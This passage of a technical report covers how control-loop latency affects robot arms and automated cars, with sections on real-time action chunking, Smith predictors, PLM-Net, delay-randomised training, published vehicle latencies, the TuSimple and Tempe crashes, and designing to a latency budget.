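If a chunk has 16 actions, the delay is 4 actions and the arm executes 5 actions between the starts of successive computations, the first four actions of the new chunk have a weight of 1. The next seven overlap with the old chunk, and their weights fall from 0.71 to 0.01. The last five have a weight of zero, so only the new observation determines them. The gradual weights matter because freezing a few actions is often not enough to stop the model from switching strategy.

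The delay cannot exceed half the length of an action chunk, because the arm needs enough actions left from the old chunk to last until the new one arrives. For π0.5, which uses one-second chunks, the limit is 0.5 s.

### How the arms coped with added delay

Black and colleagues first tested real-time chunking on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing, with delays of 0 to 4 actions. Each chunk had 8 actions, so 4 was the longest possible delay. The method tolerated delay better than the others, and its advantage grew as the delay increased. Averaging chunks did poorly even without delay.

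They then used π0.5 to control a two-armed robot. The six tasks included striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding laundry, and the trials took 28 hours of robot time. The method's own delay was about 120 ms, including 10 to 20 ms from the network connection, and the team added a further 100 or 200 ms.

| Method | No added delay | 100 ms added | 200 ms added |
|---|---|---|---|
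| Pause between chunks | Works | Slower | Slower still |
| Average overlapping chunks | Works | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |
| Real-time chunking | Works, highest average throughput | No loss | No loss |

Throughput is the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking had a statistically significant throughput advantage over pausing only with added delay. Robots using real-time chunking finished tasks sooner even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that they also made fewer mistakes. On most tasks the pausing robot reached a similar score in the end, because it could try again until time ran out. Real-time chunking succeeded clearly more often on the candle task, which allowed no second attempt.

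With averaging, 100 ms of added delay made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. The good result at 200 ms therefore depends on the method as well as the arms, which are not inherently tolerant of delay.

### What the 2026 successors change

Real-time chunking makes the motion continuous, but the robot still acts on old observations. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) describes a robot that starts computing a chunk at step 5, receives it 4 steps later and executes actions 9 to 16, so the last action is based on an observation 11 steps old. Without delay, the robot would have executed actions 5 to 12 and taken later actions from a newer plan. Delay thus forces the robot to use predictions from further ahead, which are usually less reliable.

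The corrections during refinement also increased the model's computing time on the two-armed robot, from 76 to 97 ms. Several successors avoid this extra computing on the robot by preparing the model for delay during training. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a version that receives the actions already committed and learns to predict only the ones that follow. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) also gives the committed actions to its model, which computes a chunk in 80 ms on a consumer graphics card. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports that its training method consistently outperforms earlier strategies and can be combined with corrections during execution.

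Other designs keep part of the input up to date. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), a fast action module recomputes the whole chunk at every control step from the robot's current position, while a slower module updates its interpretation of the scene. Communication with the server adds 10 to 15 ms. *RAVEL* (2026) likewise refines pending actions continuously and updates the vision-language model separately. These designs shorten the delay for the robot's own motion, but the robot cannot respond to a change that only the slow module can recognise until that module runs again.

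### Why tolerance differs between machines

The table compares the delay distances of four machines at typical delays. The speeds for the arm's hand (0.2 m/s) and the walking robot (1 m/s, the target speed in its simulator training) are assumptions. The drone's speed is the fastest at which the ball approached it, and the car's is an example of motorway speed.

| Machine | Delay | Distance | What can still react during the delay |
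|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.32 s | 6 cm | Motor controllers in the joints |
| Walking robot | 4.8 s | 4.8 m | Action policy with current images |
| Radar drone | 0.075 s | 1.1 m | Flight controller |
| Car at 108 km/h | 0.3 s | 9 m | Path-following controller, if the car has one |

A robot's tolerance of delay depends as much on its stability as on speed. The real arms in these experiments were position-controlled, which means each command specifies where the joints should be and fast motor controllers hold them there. If the next command is late, the arm stays where it is. In the simulated throwing and balancing tasks, commands specified forces, so there was no position to hold. A quadrotor cannot pause either, but its flight controller uses its own motion sensors to keep the aircraft level without waiting for camera or radar data.

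How long a plan remains useful depends on how quickly the surroundings change. A cup on a table is usually still there 0.3 s later, so the remaining 34 of an arm's 50 planned actions are still correct. In a crowded corridor, an instruction to take the second door on the left remains valid for many seconds, but pedestrians move in that time. The walking robot could therefore use old route guidance as long as it had new images of the pedestrians.

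A latency that is acceptable for slow arm tasks may be unsafe for steering a car, because a car's position error grows for as long as the wrong steering command lasts. If the target for an arm's joint is wrong by 1°, a hand 0.7 m from the joint is about 1.2 cm out of place, however long the command lasts. If a car's front wheels are wrong by 1° at 20 m/s, the car is 12 cm off its path after 0.3 s and 1.3 m off after 1 s, by the kinematic bicycle model with a 2.7 m wheelbase. By then its heading is wrong by more than 7°, so it keeps moving away from its path even after the wheels are straightened.

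A car that uses plan tracking, like the electric van, resembles the arm more closely. But the van still had to estimate its position, and its tyres and steering took time to respond. An arm measures its joint angles directly and can stop within centimetres.

The tests also measure different things. An arm that drops a shirt can pick it up again, so the mistake only lowers the measured throughput. A delay that only slows an arm down could be unacceptable for a car, because a car that leaves its lane once may hit something.

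## Offsetting delay by prediction

If steering becomes unstable because the controller acts on old information, a controller that predicts the vehicle's present state from an old observation should steer well despite the delay. Adding prediction tests this cause more directly than adding delay does, because it changes only the controller's information and leaves the sensors and actuators as slow as before. In tests by Pan and colleagues, an SUV with added delay followed its path reliably only when the controller predicted the car's motion.

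### The Smith predictor

Otto Smith published the best-known method, the Smith predictor, in 1957 for industrial processes with long delays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) describes its structure in terms of *G*, the system without its delay; *T*, the delay; and *K*, a controller designed for *G* alone.

1. *K* compares the desired value with a feedback signal and issues a command.
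2. The real system responds late, and a sensor measures its output *y*.
3. A model of *G* receives the same command and computes *y*₀, the output the system would have without delay.
4. The software delays a copy of *y*₀ by the assumed delay. The result, *y*ₙ, is what the sensor should be measuring now.
5. The feedback signal is *y* − *y*ₙ + *y*₀.

If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system, *y* and *y*ₙ cancel and the controller receives *y*₀, as if there were no delay. Otherwise, *y* − *y*ₙ contains the effects of model errors and disturbances.

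With ordinary feedback, the response from the desired value to the actual one is *KGT* / (1 + *KGT*). With the predictor, it is *KGT* / (1 + *KG*). The predictor removes the delay from the denominator, which determines stability. *T* remains in the numerator, so a slow actuator still responds late.

The car in the earlier example starts 1 m to the right of its path, with a gain of 2 per second and measurements that are 1 s old. Under ordinary feedback, its swings keep growing. With prediction, the controller also accounts for the sideways movement it has commanded during the last second, which in this simple model is *y*₀ − *y*ₙ. After 0.2 s the measured error is still 1 m, but the controller has already commanded 0.33 m of movement, so it corrects for only 0.67 m. The error falls to 0.14 m after 1 s and 0.02 m after 2 s, and the car never crosses its path.

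### Why the standard form fails on unstable systems

The controller and predictor together form a single block:

*K* / (1 + *KG* · (1 − e^(−*s*τ)))

Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg point out in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) that the poles of *G* become zeros of this block. If a broomstick's tilt grows as e^(*pt*), *G* is infinite at *s* = *p*, so the block's gain there is zero. The block therefore produces no correction that grows with the tilt, and the stick falls.

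A single pole at zero is the exception, because 1 − e^(−*s*τ) is also zero there and cancels the pole. The first-order example has one such pole, so the predictor works. The kinematic bicycle model has two, because the steering angle accumulates into heading and heading into sideways position. This term cancels only one of them, so the standard form of the predictor fails for lane keeping even though the car does not diverge exponentially.

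This failure may not show up in a short simulation. Wafi put a standard Smith predictor around a neural network trained without delay, and the network kept an unstable simulated process near its target at the delays shown. Wafi cautions that runs of limited length do not prove that every hidden error stays bounded.

The remedy is to correct the model with measurements. Cao and colleagues describe an estimator that models both the system and the delay and adjusts its estimates whenever a delayed measurement arrives. It can stabilise unstable systems. *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025) changes the predictor itself to stabilise such systems.

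### Predicting the vehicle's state from its own commands

A vehicle's software can also start from the last measured position and heading and calculate where the commands sent since then will have taken the vehicle. Festl and Stolz, in *A nonlinear dead-time compensation method for path tracking control*, give the calculation for the kinematic bicycle model. During a short step Δ*t* with speed *v*, wheelbase ℓ and front-wheel angle δ, the car turns at the rate *q* = *v* · tan(δ) / ℓ. Relative to its heading at the start of the step:

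- its heading changes by *q* · Δ*t*
- it moves forward by (*v*/*q*) · sin(*q*Δ*t*)
- it moves sideways by (*v*/*q*) · (1 − cos(*q*Δ*t*))

For example, a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travels at 20 m/s with a latency of 100 ms and sends a steering command every 50 ms. An image shows the car 40 cm to the right of its path and pointing 1° to the right. Two commands are still pending, 0.5° left and then 1° left.

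| Time after the image | Wheel angle during the step | Heading | Distance right of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | – | 1.00° right | 40.0 cm |
| 50 ms | 0.5° left | 0.81° right | 41.6 cm |
| 100 ms | 1.0° left | 0.44° right | 42.7 cm |

By the time a new command takes effect, the pending commands will have removed more than half of the 1° heading error. Without prediction, the controller would correct for the full 1° and turn too far.

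Festl and Stolz avoid the Smith predictor's instability by using only the shape of the model's path during the delay. They rotate this segment to match the car's measured heading and attach it to the measured position, so it does not matter if the model has drifted from the real car. In an idealised simulation with a known delay of 1 s, the car followed exactly the same path as it did without delay, but one second later.

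Werner and colleagues used prediction to stop the growing swings of their drifting Mercedes-AMG, which spun out without prediction. Their predictor uses the latest measurements and the commands already sent to simulate the car 170 ms ahead in steps of 10 ms. They chose 170 ms by experiment, and it lies between the average delays of the steering (140 ms) and the engine's torque (280 ms).

This is good evidence of cause, because the actuators were just as slow in both cases. But the delay was in the actuators, and a precise satellite and inertial system measured the car's position, so the test does not show how well prediction works from delayed camera images. The team also has no mathematical proof that the loop is stable.

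### When the assumed delay is wrong

A predictor that assumes too short a delay corrects only part of it. If it assumes too long a delay, the controller acts on a state the car has not yet reached when the command takes effect. At 10 m/s, overestimating the delay by 0.1 s makes the car start each turn 1 m early.

For a stable system with an otherwise exact model, Wafi derives a condition that guarantees stability:

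error in the assumed delay × largest value of ω · |Φ₀(iω)| < 1

Here Φ₀ = *KG* / (1 + *KG*) is the response of the loop without delay. If that loop shrinks errors exponentially at a rate *k*, the largest value is *k*, so the error in the assumed delay must be below 1/*k*. At *k* = 2 per second, the guarantee holds for errors below 0.5 s, however long the delay is. Without a predictor, the same loop becomes unstable at a total delay of 0.79 s. A faster controller requires a more accurate delay estimate, just as it tolerates less delay without a predictor.

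Festl and Stolz simulated a car with tyre slip at 11.1 m/s on bends with a radius of at least 27 m. The effective delay was about 0.4 s, and they set the predictor to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 s. Prediction improved tracking for all three controllers. At 0.4 s, tracking was far better than without prediction and better than at 0.2 s, but still worse than in a car without delay. When they made the model's wheelbase 10% too short, the tracking error grew only slightly, but the steering oscillated at high speed.

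Jitter makes it risky for a predictor to assume a fixed delay. On the model car of Couto and colleagues, a predictor set to the median delay would have underestimated the delay of the slowest frame by about 250 ms. The software can calculate the age of each image from its timestamp, but it must still estimate how long the steering will take to respond, as openpilot does for each car. In simulations by Li and colleagues, designing for the actual delay profile also worked better than designing for the average.

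### PLM-Net

In *PLM-Net*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) trained a neural network to predict the steering command instead of the car's position. They first described the system in 2024. Their earlier system, ANEC, also predicted future commands, but it assumed a constant delay and blended two networks with weights set by hand.

PLM-Net has two parts. The base model is an ordinary lane-keeping network with about six million parameters, similar to NVIDIA's PilotNet. It computes a steering command from one camera image and the car's speed. Khalil and Kwon leave it unchanged and add a "timed action prediction model", which receives the base model's command and internal description of the image and speed. The added model has five branches, which predict the commands the driver would give 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35 s after the image. Each branch learns from recorded commands shifted by its own delay,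 as in label shifting.

While driving, PLM-Net measures the current delay and interpolates between the commands predicted for the two nearest delays. For a delay of 0.22 s, it adds 60% of the 0.20 s command to 40% of the 0.25 s command. Below 0.15 s, it interpolates between the base model's command and the 0.15 s command. The extra network raises the average inference time from 2.4 to 5.9 ms.

Khalil and Kwon trained both parts on one person's simulated driving and tested them on a different track, at about 60 km/h and without traffic. They added constant delays of 0.15 to 0.30 s, and a delay that varied between 0 and 0.35 s. The steering error in the table is the average difference from the base model's steering without delay, on a scale where full lock is 1. The Fréchet distance measures how far the car's path strays from the lane centre at the worst point, and the area is the total area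 between the path and the lane centre. Both are measured over the whole track, and the paper gives no units. Without delay, the base model had a Fréchet distance of 2.2 and an area of 4,658.

| Delay | Steering error: base / PLM-Net | Fréchet distance: base / PLM-Net | Area: base / PLM-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 0.171 / 0.053 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 15,947 / 13,035 |
| 0.20 s | 0.192 / 0.073 | 5.5 / 3.4 | 23,045 / 39,523 |
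| 0.25 s | 0.335 / 0.092 | 18.9 / 5.4 | 25,958 / 91,195 |
| 0.30 s | 0.226 / 0.071 | 28.4 / 7.0 | 93,980 / 80,617 |
| 0 to 0.35 s | 0.334 / 0.071 | 7.7 / 3.6 | 26,498 / 29,127 |

PLM-Net reduced the steering error by 62% to 79%, even though the images were just as old as before. Most of the base model's steering error therefore came from commands that no longer matched the car's situation.

The results for the car's path are less consistent. PLM-Net greatly reduced the Fréchet distance at 0.25 and 0.30 s but slightly increased it at 0.15 s. It increased the area at 0.20 s, 0.25 s and the varying delay, although Khalil and Kwon list the area among the improvements. In separate measurements of a straight, a left turn and a right turn, PLM-Net reduced the area at every delay. These areas are far smaller than those for the full track, mostly in the tens or hundreds, so the full-track figures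 may partly reflect how the measure handles a long, winding path.

Steering error alone is a poor measure of how well the car drove. The base model's error was lower with a delay of 0.30 s than with 0.25 s, but its path was much worse. Each result comes from a single run, because the simulator gives identical results when a run is repeated. A slightly different starting position might change the figures. The simulation supplied the exact delay, which a real car would have to measure. Khalil and Kwon did not test delays above 0.35 s, because the base model then left the track.

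PLM-Net also doesn't take its own recent commands as input. It learns what a driver usually does 0.2 s after a similar image, but the correct command depends on what the car has already begun to do.

### Adding pending commands to the state

In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a decision problem, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. With delay, the latest observation and the chosen action are not enough, because earlier commands have yet to take effect. If an image shows the car 40 cm to the right of its path, the best new command depends on whether the pending commands steer left or straight ahead.

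Adding the pending commands to the observed state turns a control problem with delay into one without delay. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, prove that when the delay is constant, the two problems differ only in the number of states. They also give a result for random delays. *Sampling to Achieve the Goal* (2024) credits the constant-delay case to earlier work by Altman and Nain.

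Including the pending commands in the state makes the state space much larger. With *S* observed states, *A* possible actions and *d* pending commands, there are *S* · *A*^*d* states. At 20 commands per second, a delay of 0.3 s leaves six commands pending. If the steering has ten settings, each observed state becomes a million states. A neural network needs only six more input numbers, but it must learn to act correctly for many more combinations. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this growth as a scaling problem for long delays.

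The larger state lets a controller make the best possible use of an old observation, but its best result can still be worse than with a fresh observation, as Huang and colleagues proved for fine-tuned networks.

### Training with delay

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, so developers can include delay in the simulator where it trains. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) sorts methods for dealing with delay into three groups: adding pending actions to the state, predicting the current state, and handling random or unknown delays.

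Holding every action until the longest possible delay has passed makes a varying delay constant. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) calls this overly conservative when most delays are short. Its method selects the action to carry out only once the delay is known. PLM-Net also chooses among commands for different delays, but it must know the delay when it computes the command.

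Developers of drones and robots often randomise the delay during training without telling the network its value:

- *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained racing drones with random actuation delays of up to 40 ms. The networks then flew real drones without further training.
- *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used delays of 4 to 36 ms for an aerobatic drone.
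- *NavRL++* (2026) fine-tuned a robot navigation network with random delays in its inputs and delays of 0 to 40 ms in its actions, along with other disturbances such as sensor noise. This made the network more robust to differences between simulation and reality.

These projects also varied other things, such as the drone's mass or air resistance, so their success does not show how much the delay training contributed. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It reports that simulated delay was essential to stop a humanoid robot from jittering. Random delays made training difficult, so the developers used a constant delay of one time step in half of the simulated environments.

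Training with a constant delay may not be enough when commands travel over a network. In *CALF* (2026), training with a constant 50 ms delay gave only partial robustness, because jitter and lost packets caused most of the harm. However, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, too much variation during training can make a racing policy overly cautious. A policy without information about the current delay must steer in a way that works across the whole range of delays, which usually means reacting more gently.

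All the delays specified in these projects are 50 ms or less. Most of the simulated cars began to fail at 150 to 300 ms, so success with drones and humanoids does not show that the same training would work for a car at those longer delays.

### Events that begin during the delay

Prediction uses the last observation and the commands sent since, so it cannot account for a gust of wind or a swerving cyclist if the observation contains no sign of it. In Wafi's equations for the Smith predictor, a disturbance goes uncorrected for one full delay, and then the error shrinks as it would in a loop without delay.

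Suppose a car with a latency of 0.3 s is driving exactly on its path. Just after the camera takes an image, a steady crosswind begins to push the car sideways at 0.2 m/s. The car drifts 6 cm in the 0.3 s before any correction begins, with or without a predictor.

In a steady wind, the standard predictor makes the lasting error worse. With an ordinary controller, the car settles 10 cm off the path, where the controller's correction of 0.2 m/s balances the wind. The predictor counts the 6 cm of movement commanded during the last 0.3 s but not the 6 cm the wind pushed the car back in that time, so the car settles 16 cm off the path. Software can remove the extra 6 cm by estimating the wind from the difference between the predicted and measured positions, but only after the wind has moved the car.

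Other road users can change course even more suddenly. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and, just after its camera takes an image, another car moves into its lane 10 m ahead at 25 m/s. With a latency of 0.3 s, the gap shrinks by 1.5 m before the brakes act. Braking at 6 m/s² until the speeds match takes another 2.1 m, leaving 6.4 m. With a latency of 1.5 s, only 0.4 m is left, and with 2 s the cars collide by the time braking begins. If the other car's indicator was already flashing in the image, a network could predict the lane change and brake early. Without such a sign, even a perfect model of the first car's motion would not prevent the collision at 2 s.

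## Vehicles in service: published latencies and crash records

Makers of automated vehicles measure delay over different parts of the control loop, so their latency figures are hard to compare. Crash records are even less informative about delay, because a car that reacts late looks the same from outside whether the cause was a slow camera, a slow computer or a rule in its software.

### From pixels to a planned path

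The robotaxi operator Waymo reports a significant cut in "pixels-to-actuation" latency in its blog post *A look under our trunk* (2026). It attributes the cut to optimising the computing workload "across every percentile", which would include the slowest cycles as well as the typical ones. A chart compares earlier and current latency, but neither its caption nor the text gives a figure in milliseconds. Waymo also doesn't say whether "actuation" means sending the command or the wheels starting to turn. On a car with slow steering, the two definitions could give latencies more than 100 ms apart.

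NVIDIA's latency figure covers an interval that ends earlier, when the model outputs a trajectory. Its Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model for other companies to build on, has about two billion parameters and runs on NVIDIA's vehicle computer, DRIVE AGX Thor. An AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) gives the latency from pixel to trajectory as 160 to 190 ms. NVIDIA warns that such summaries may be incomplete.

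The figure excludes path tracking and steering response. Adding the 140 ms steering delay of Werner and colleagues' Mercedes-AMG would bring the total to at least 300 to 330 ms, or 9 to 10 m of travel at 30 m/s. That is well above the 100 ms *SWIFT* recommends for closed-loop driving, but *SWIFT* tested held commands, whereas Alpamayo 2 Edge produces a path for a controller to track. According to Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*, a Chinese trade-press article, each path has 64 points and covers 6.4 s, so a 190 ms delay uses up only 3% of it.

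The model takes in 22 images from six cameras, and the oldest are 2 s old. The 160 to 190 ms figure leaves out that age if timing starts at the newest image, as it did on the electric van. The model writes out its reasoning only when it classifies a scene as complex, and Leiphone points out that longer text takes longer to generate. Latency may therefore be highest in difficult traffic, where a late reaction matters most. The summary does not specify whether the figure covers scenes both with and without written reasoning.

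Earlier models in the series were much slower. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) cut the time for computing six trajectories from 13.33 s to 4.10 s in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*. On the electric van, Alpamayo-1.5 took twice as long per plan as in the laboratory, so a vehicle computer may be slower than its test-bench figure once the sensors and recording software are also running.

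### A race car, stage by stage

Racing teams have published more detail. *TUM autonomous motorsport* (2022) describes the software with which a team from the Technical University of Munich entered the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a competition for full-size driverless race cars. The team timed the main modules at the final race of one event:

| Module | Mean (ms) | Median (ms) | Slowest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
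| Clustering (grouping laser-scanner points into objects) | 89.1 | 94.1 | 258.8 |
| Predicting the other cars' paths | 4.8 | 4.3 | 18.2 |
| Planning | 103.8 | 105.1 | 237.5 |
| Control | 6.4 | 6.8 | 11.3 |

The delay from the sensor's output to the controller's output averaged 305 ms when the car detected objects by laser scanner and 178 ms when it used radar. The actuators added about 60 ms, which the team estimated by comparing the controller's target values with the actual ones. The total delay was therefore about 365 ms with the laser scanner and 238 ms with radar.

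The four modules account for 204 ms of the 305 ms. The other third was spent on further processing steps, waiting and communication between modules, which run on different cycles. Planning, a search through possible paths, took more than half of the radar chain's time, so a faster perception network would have helped less than the size of such networks suggests. The software had no fixed deadlines. If the slowest clustering and planning runs had coincided, those two modules alone would have taken almost half a second.

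The 305 ms is the time the car needs to react to another car. Its steering loop is much faster because the controller that tracks the plan runs 100 times a second. To compensate for planning time, the team started each new plan from the point the car should reach on the previous plan by the end of an average planning run.

In *An Analysis of Software Latency for a High-Speed Autonomous Race Car*, Betz, Karle and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of software with trace points, which record the time whenever data passes a given place in the program. They measured high-speed runs, obstacle avoidance and races with several cars separately. Some relationships between the modules' run times were linear and others were complex, differences that one average per module can hide.

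At racing speed, a car travels far even during a short delay. In *Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion and Object Tracking for Autonomous Racing* (2023), laser-scanner detections reached the program that tracks other cars an average of 151 ms after the sensor's timestamp, and radar detections after 62 ms. The car had moved 6.2 m and 3.0 m by then, and 20 m in the worst case. The tracker corrects each detection for its age. The paper cites the small tracking errors as proof that the correction works, although a run without it would have been a more direct test.

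*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that a student racing team measured a latency of 277 ms for its 2025 software, and compares this with typical human reaction times at the wheel of 600 to 700 ms. The paper calls a direct comparison difficult because people may react faster when they know the track. The human figure also includes the time taken to move a hand or foot, whereas the team's figure is for the software. Neither figure measures how well the driver keeps a car stable, because steering around a familiar bend relies far more on anticipation than on reacting to surprises.

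### Steering lag in production cars

openpilot's estimate of each car's steering delay covers the part of the loop that NVIDIA leaves out. *openpilot 0.9.9* lists three components: processing time in the system, the delay of the steering actuator, and the lag in the car's response. In that release, the estimator ran in the background without affecting the steering, so that the developers could check its results first.

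The release notes give no values, but openpilot's code indicates their size. In one version, the routine that estimates how strongly a car responds to steering uses a lag equal to 0.2 s plus an actuator delay set for each car model.

The table shows which part of the loop each figure covers. It includes the production driving computer that Saito and colleagues measured.

| System | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average or range |
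|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | First pixel | Actuation | No figure in the text |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | Pixels | Planned path | 160–190 ms |
| Production computer | Camera shutter | Planner output | 296 ms |
| Indy car, laser scanner | Sensor output | Controller output | 305 ms |
| Indy car, radar | Sensor output | Controller output | 178 ms |
| openpilot | Steering request | Car's sideways response | Above 0.2 s (assumed in code) |

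None of these figures covers the whole path from light entering the camera to the car changing direction. Adding NVIDIA's figure to openpilot's gives at least 360 to 390 ms, but nobody has built a car with that combination, and the sum may count some processing time twice.

### What US crash reports contain

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, or with driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. In a comment to the agency, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles (IIHS supports keeping a unified system).

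The reports do not appear to record the latency of the control loop. NHTSA said in a May 2026 notice that it had also shortened the form by dropping data that are not "safety critical". In its *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, NHTSA warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that a company's access to crash data may affect what it reports. A maker whose cars automatically send it data will learn of crashes that another maker would miss.

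If a crash report doesn't give the latency, readers can't tell a slow control loop from a wrong decision. When a car hits a braking vehicle, the software may have received the image late, processed it too slowly or misjudged the gap. When a car weaves out of its lane, the cause could be delay, a badly tuned controller or a misread lane marking.

In April 2022, a self-driving TuSimple truck veered left on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, and scraped a concrete barrier before the safety driver regained control. According to an internal company report obtained by the *Wall Street Journal*, the truck had carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) quotes the company's report to NHTSA. In it, the company blamed human error, saying the crew had tried to engage the system before its computer was initialised.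 The quoted passages do not mention the age of the steering command.

This was a failure to delete an old command, which a check on the command's age would have prevented but a faster computer would not. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that a truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. That limit makes sense for the time since the computer issued the command. It would be impossible to meet if it applied to the observation behind the command, which is several times older than the limit in every system with a published figure.

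### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

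| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | The software finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | It predicts a bicycle fully in its path and can no longer steer around it; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
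| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber had built in the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

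The pause deliberately delayed braking, so it is not evidence about steering stability. It was also more than three times as long as the Indy car's software latency. Most of the lost time came before the pause. The software detected the woman 5.6 s before impact but took another 4.4 s to recognise an emergency, because it discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her and so could not determine that she was crossing the road.

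Removing the pause alone would probably have changed little. The software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision, and by 1.2 s before impact it could not do so within its own limits. Without the pause, it would have sounded the alert and begun the gradual slowdown a second earlier. If it had also been allowed to brake just to reduce the impact speed, the car would still have hit at roughly 50 to 56 km/h instead of 63 km/h, because the software limited how fast braking could build up. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the first instant would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h.

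Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its emergency braking system would have responded, assuming ideal sensors. The system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber's system switched off Volvo's while driving the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere.

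NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB did not mention the pause in its statement of probable cause, but in a separate finding it criticised the design for not braking in an emergency when a crash was unavoidable. Uber later allowed such braking and changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

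Because of a slight communication delay, the investigators could not tell whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

### Why there is no crash rate per millisecond

To calculate how much each extra millisecond of delay raises crash risk, researchers would need the latency of many vehicles, the distance each one drove at that latency, and a record of its crashes. Crash reports provide only part of the crash data. An average latency for each model would not be enough, since a single slow cycle just before a crash could matter more than the usual delay.

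Comparing fleets would not isolate the effect of latency on crashes, even if every company published its latency. Over eight years, Waymo increased its computing power twentyfold while also developing new sensors, chips and driving software. If its crash rate fell in that time, shorter latency could explain some of the improvement, but so could sharper cameras or better predictions. Companies also operate in different cities, at different speeds and in different weather.

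Designers adapt vehicles to their latency, which can hide or even reverse its effect on crash records. A company with a slow system may have few crashes because its vehicles drive slowly, keep longer gaps or avoid motorways. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the slowest network had no collisions because it never left the start. Engineers can also design the controller to compensate for delay. *Adaptive Actuator Delay Compensation for a Vehicle Lateral Control System* (2023) notes that significant lag in the steering actuator requires compensation to keep the car stable, so a production car with slow steering should already have some. A comparison of such cars therefore measures only the harm from delay that remains after compensation.

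Crashes are also rare, so detecting a small effect of latency on them would take a great deal of driving. Suppose one fleet has about one reportable crash per million miles, and an otherwise identical fleet with 50 ms more latency has a crash rate 10% higher. Each fleet would have to drive about 1.6 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. If the extra latency doubled the crash rate, about 24 million miles per fleet would be enough.

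A company could instead compare fast and slow cycles within its own fleet, using near misses as well as crashes. That removes the differences between vehicles, but a crowded junction can take longer to process than an empty road and is also more dangerous, so slow cycles would coincide with more near misses even if the delay did no harm. Adding delay at random would separate the effect of delay from that of road conditions, but it would expose other road users to a risk they had not agreed to. The company could run a safer test when it speeds up its software without changing anything else, by installing the update on randomly chosen cars first.

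## Designing a system to a latency budget

Prediction offsets only part of a delay, so designers also limit the delay itself. They start with how quickly and steadily the vehicle must steer, calculate the longest delay that still lets it do so, and divide that time among the parts of the control loop.

### From steering performance to inference time

Suppose a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase travels at 20 m/s and must return to its path within about 3 s of a disturbance. In the kinematic bicycle model, well-damped steering gains that achieve this give a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s and a phase margin of 65° before any delay. If the designer wants to keep a margin of 40°, the delay may take up 25° of phase, or 0.436 radians. Dividing this by the crossover frequency, as in the delay-margin formula, gives a delay budget of 0.145 s for the whole loop.

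| Part of the loop | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Permitted total | 145 |
| Steering actuator | −50 |
| Camera | −25 |
| Half of a 50 ms control period | −25 |
| Left for inference | 45 |

The actuator and camera times are example values. The 45 ms must also cover image decoding, communication and any waiting between programs, which leaves less than 45 ms for the network itself.

The fixed parts take up 100 of the 145 ms, so a modest change elsewhere has a large effect on inference:

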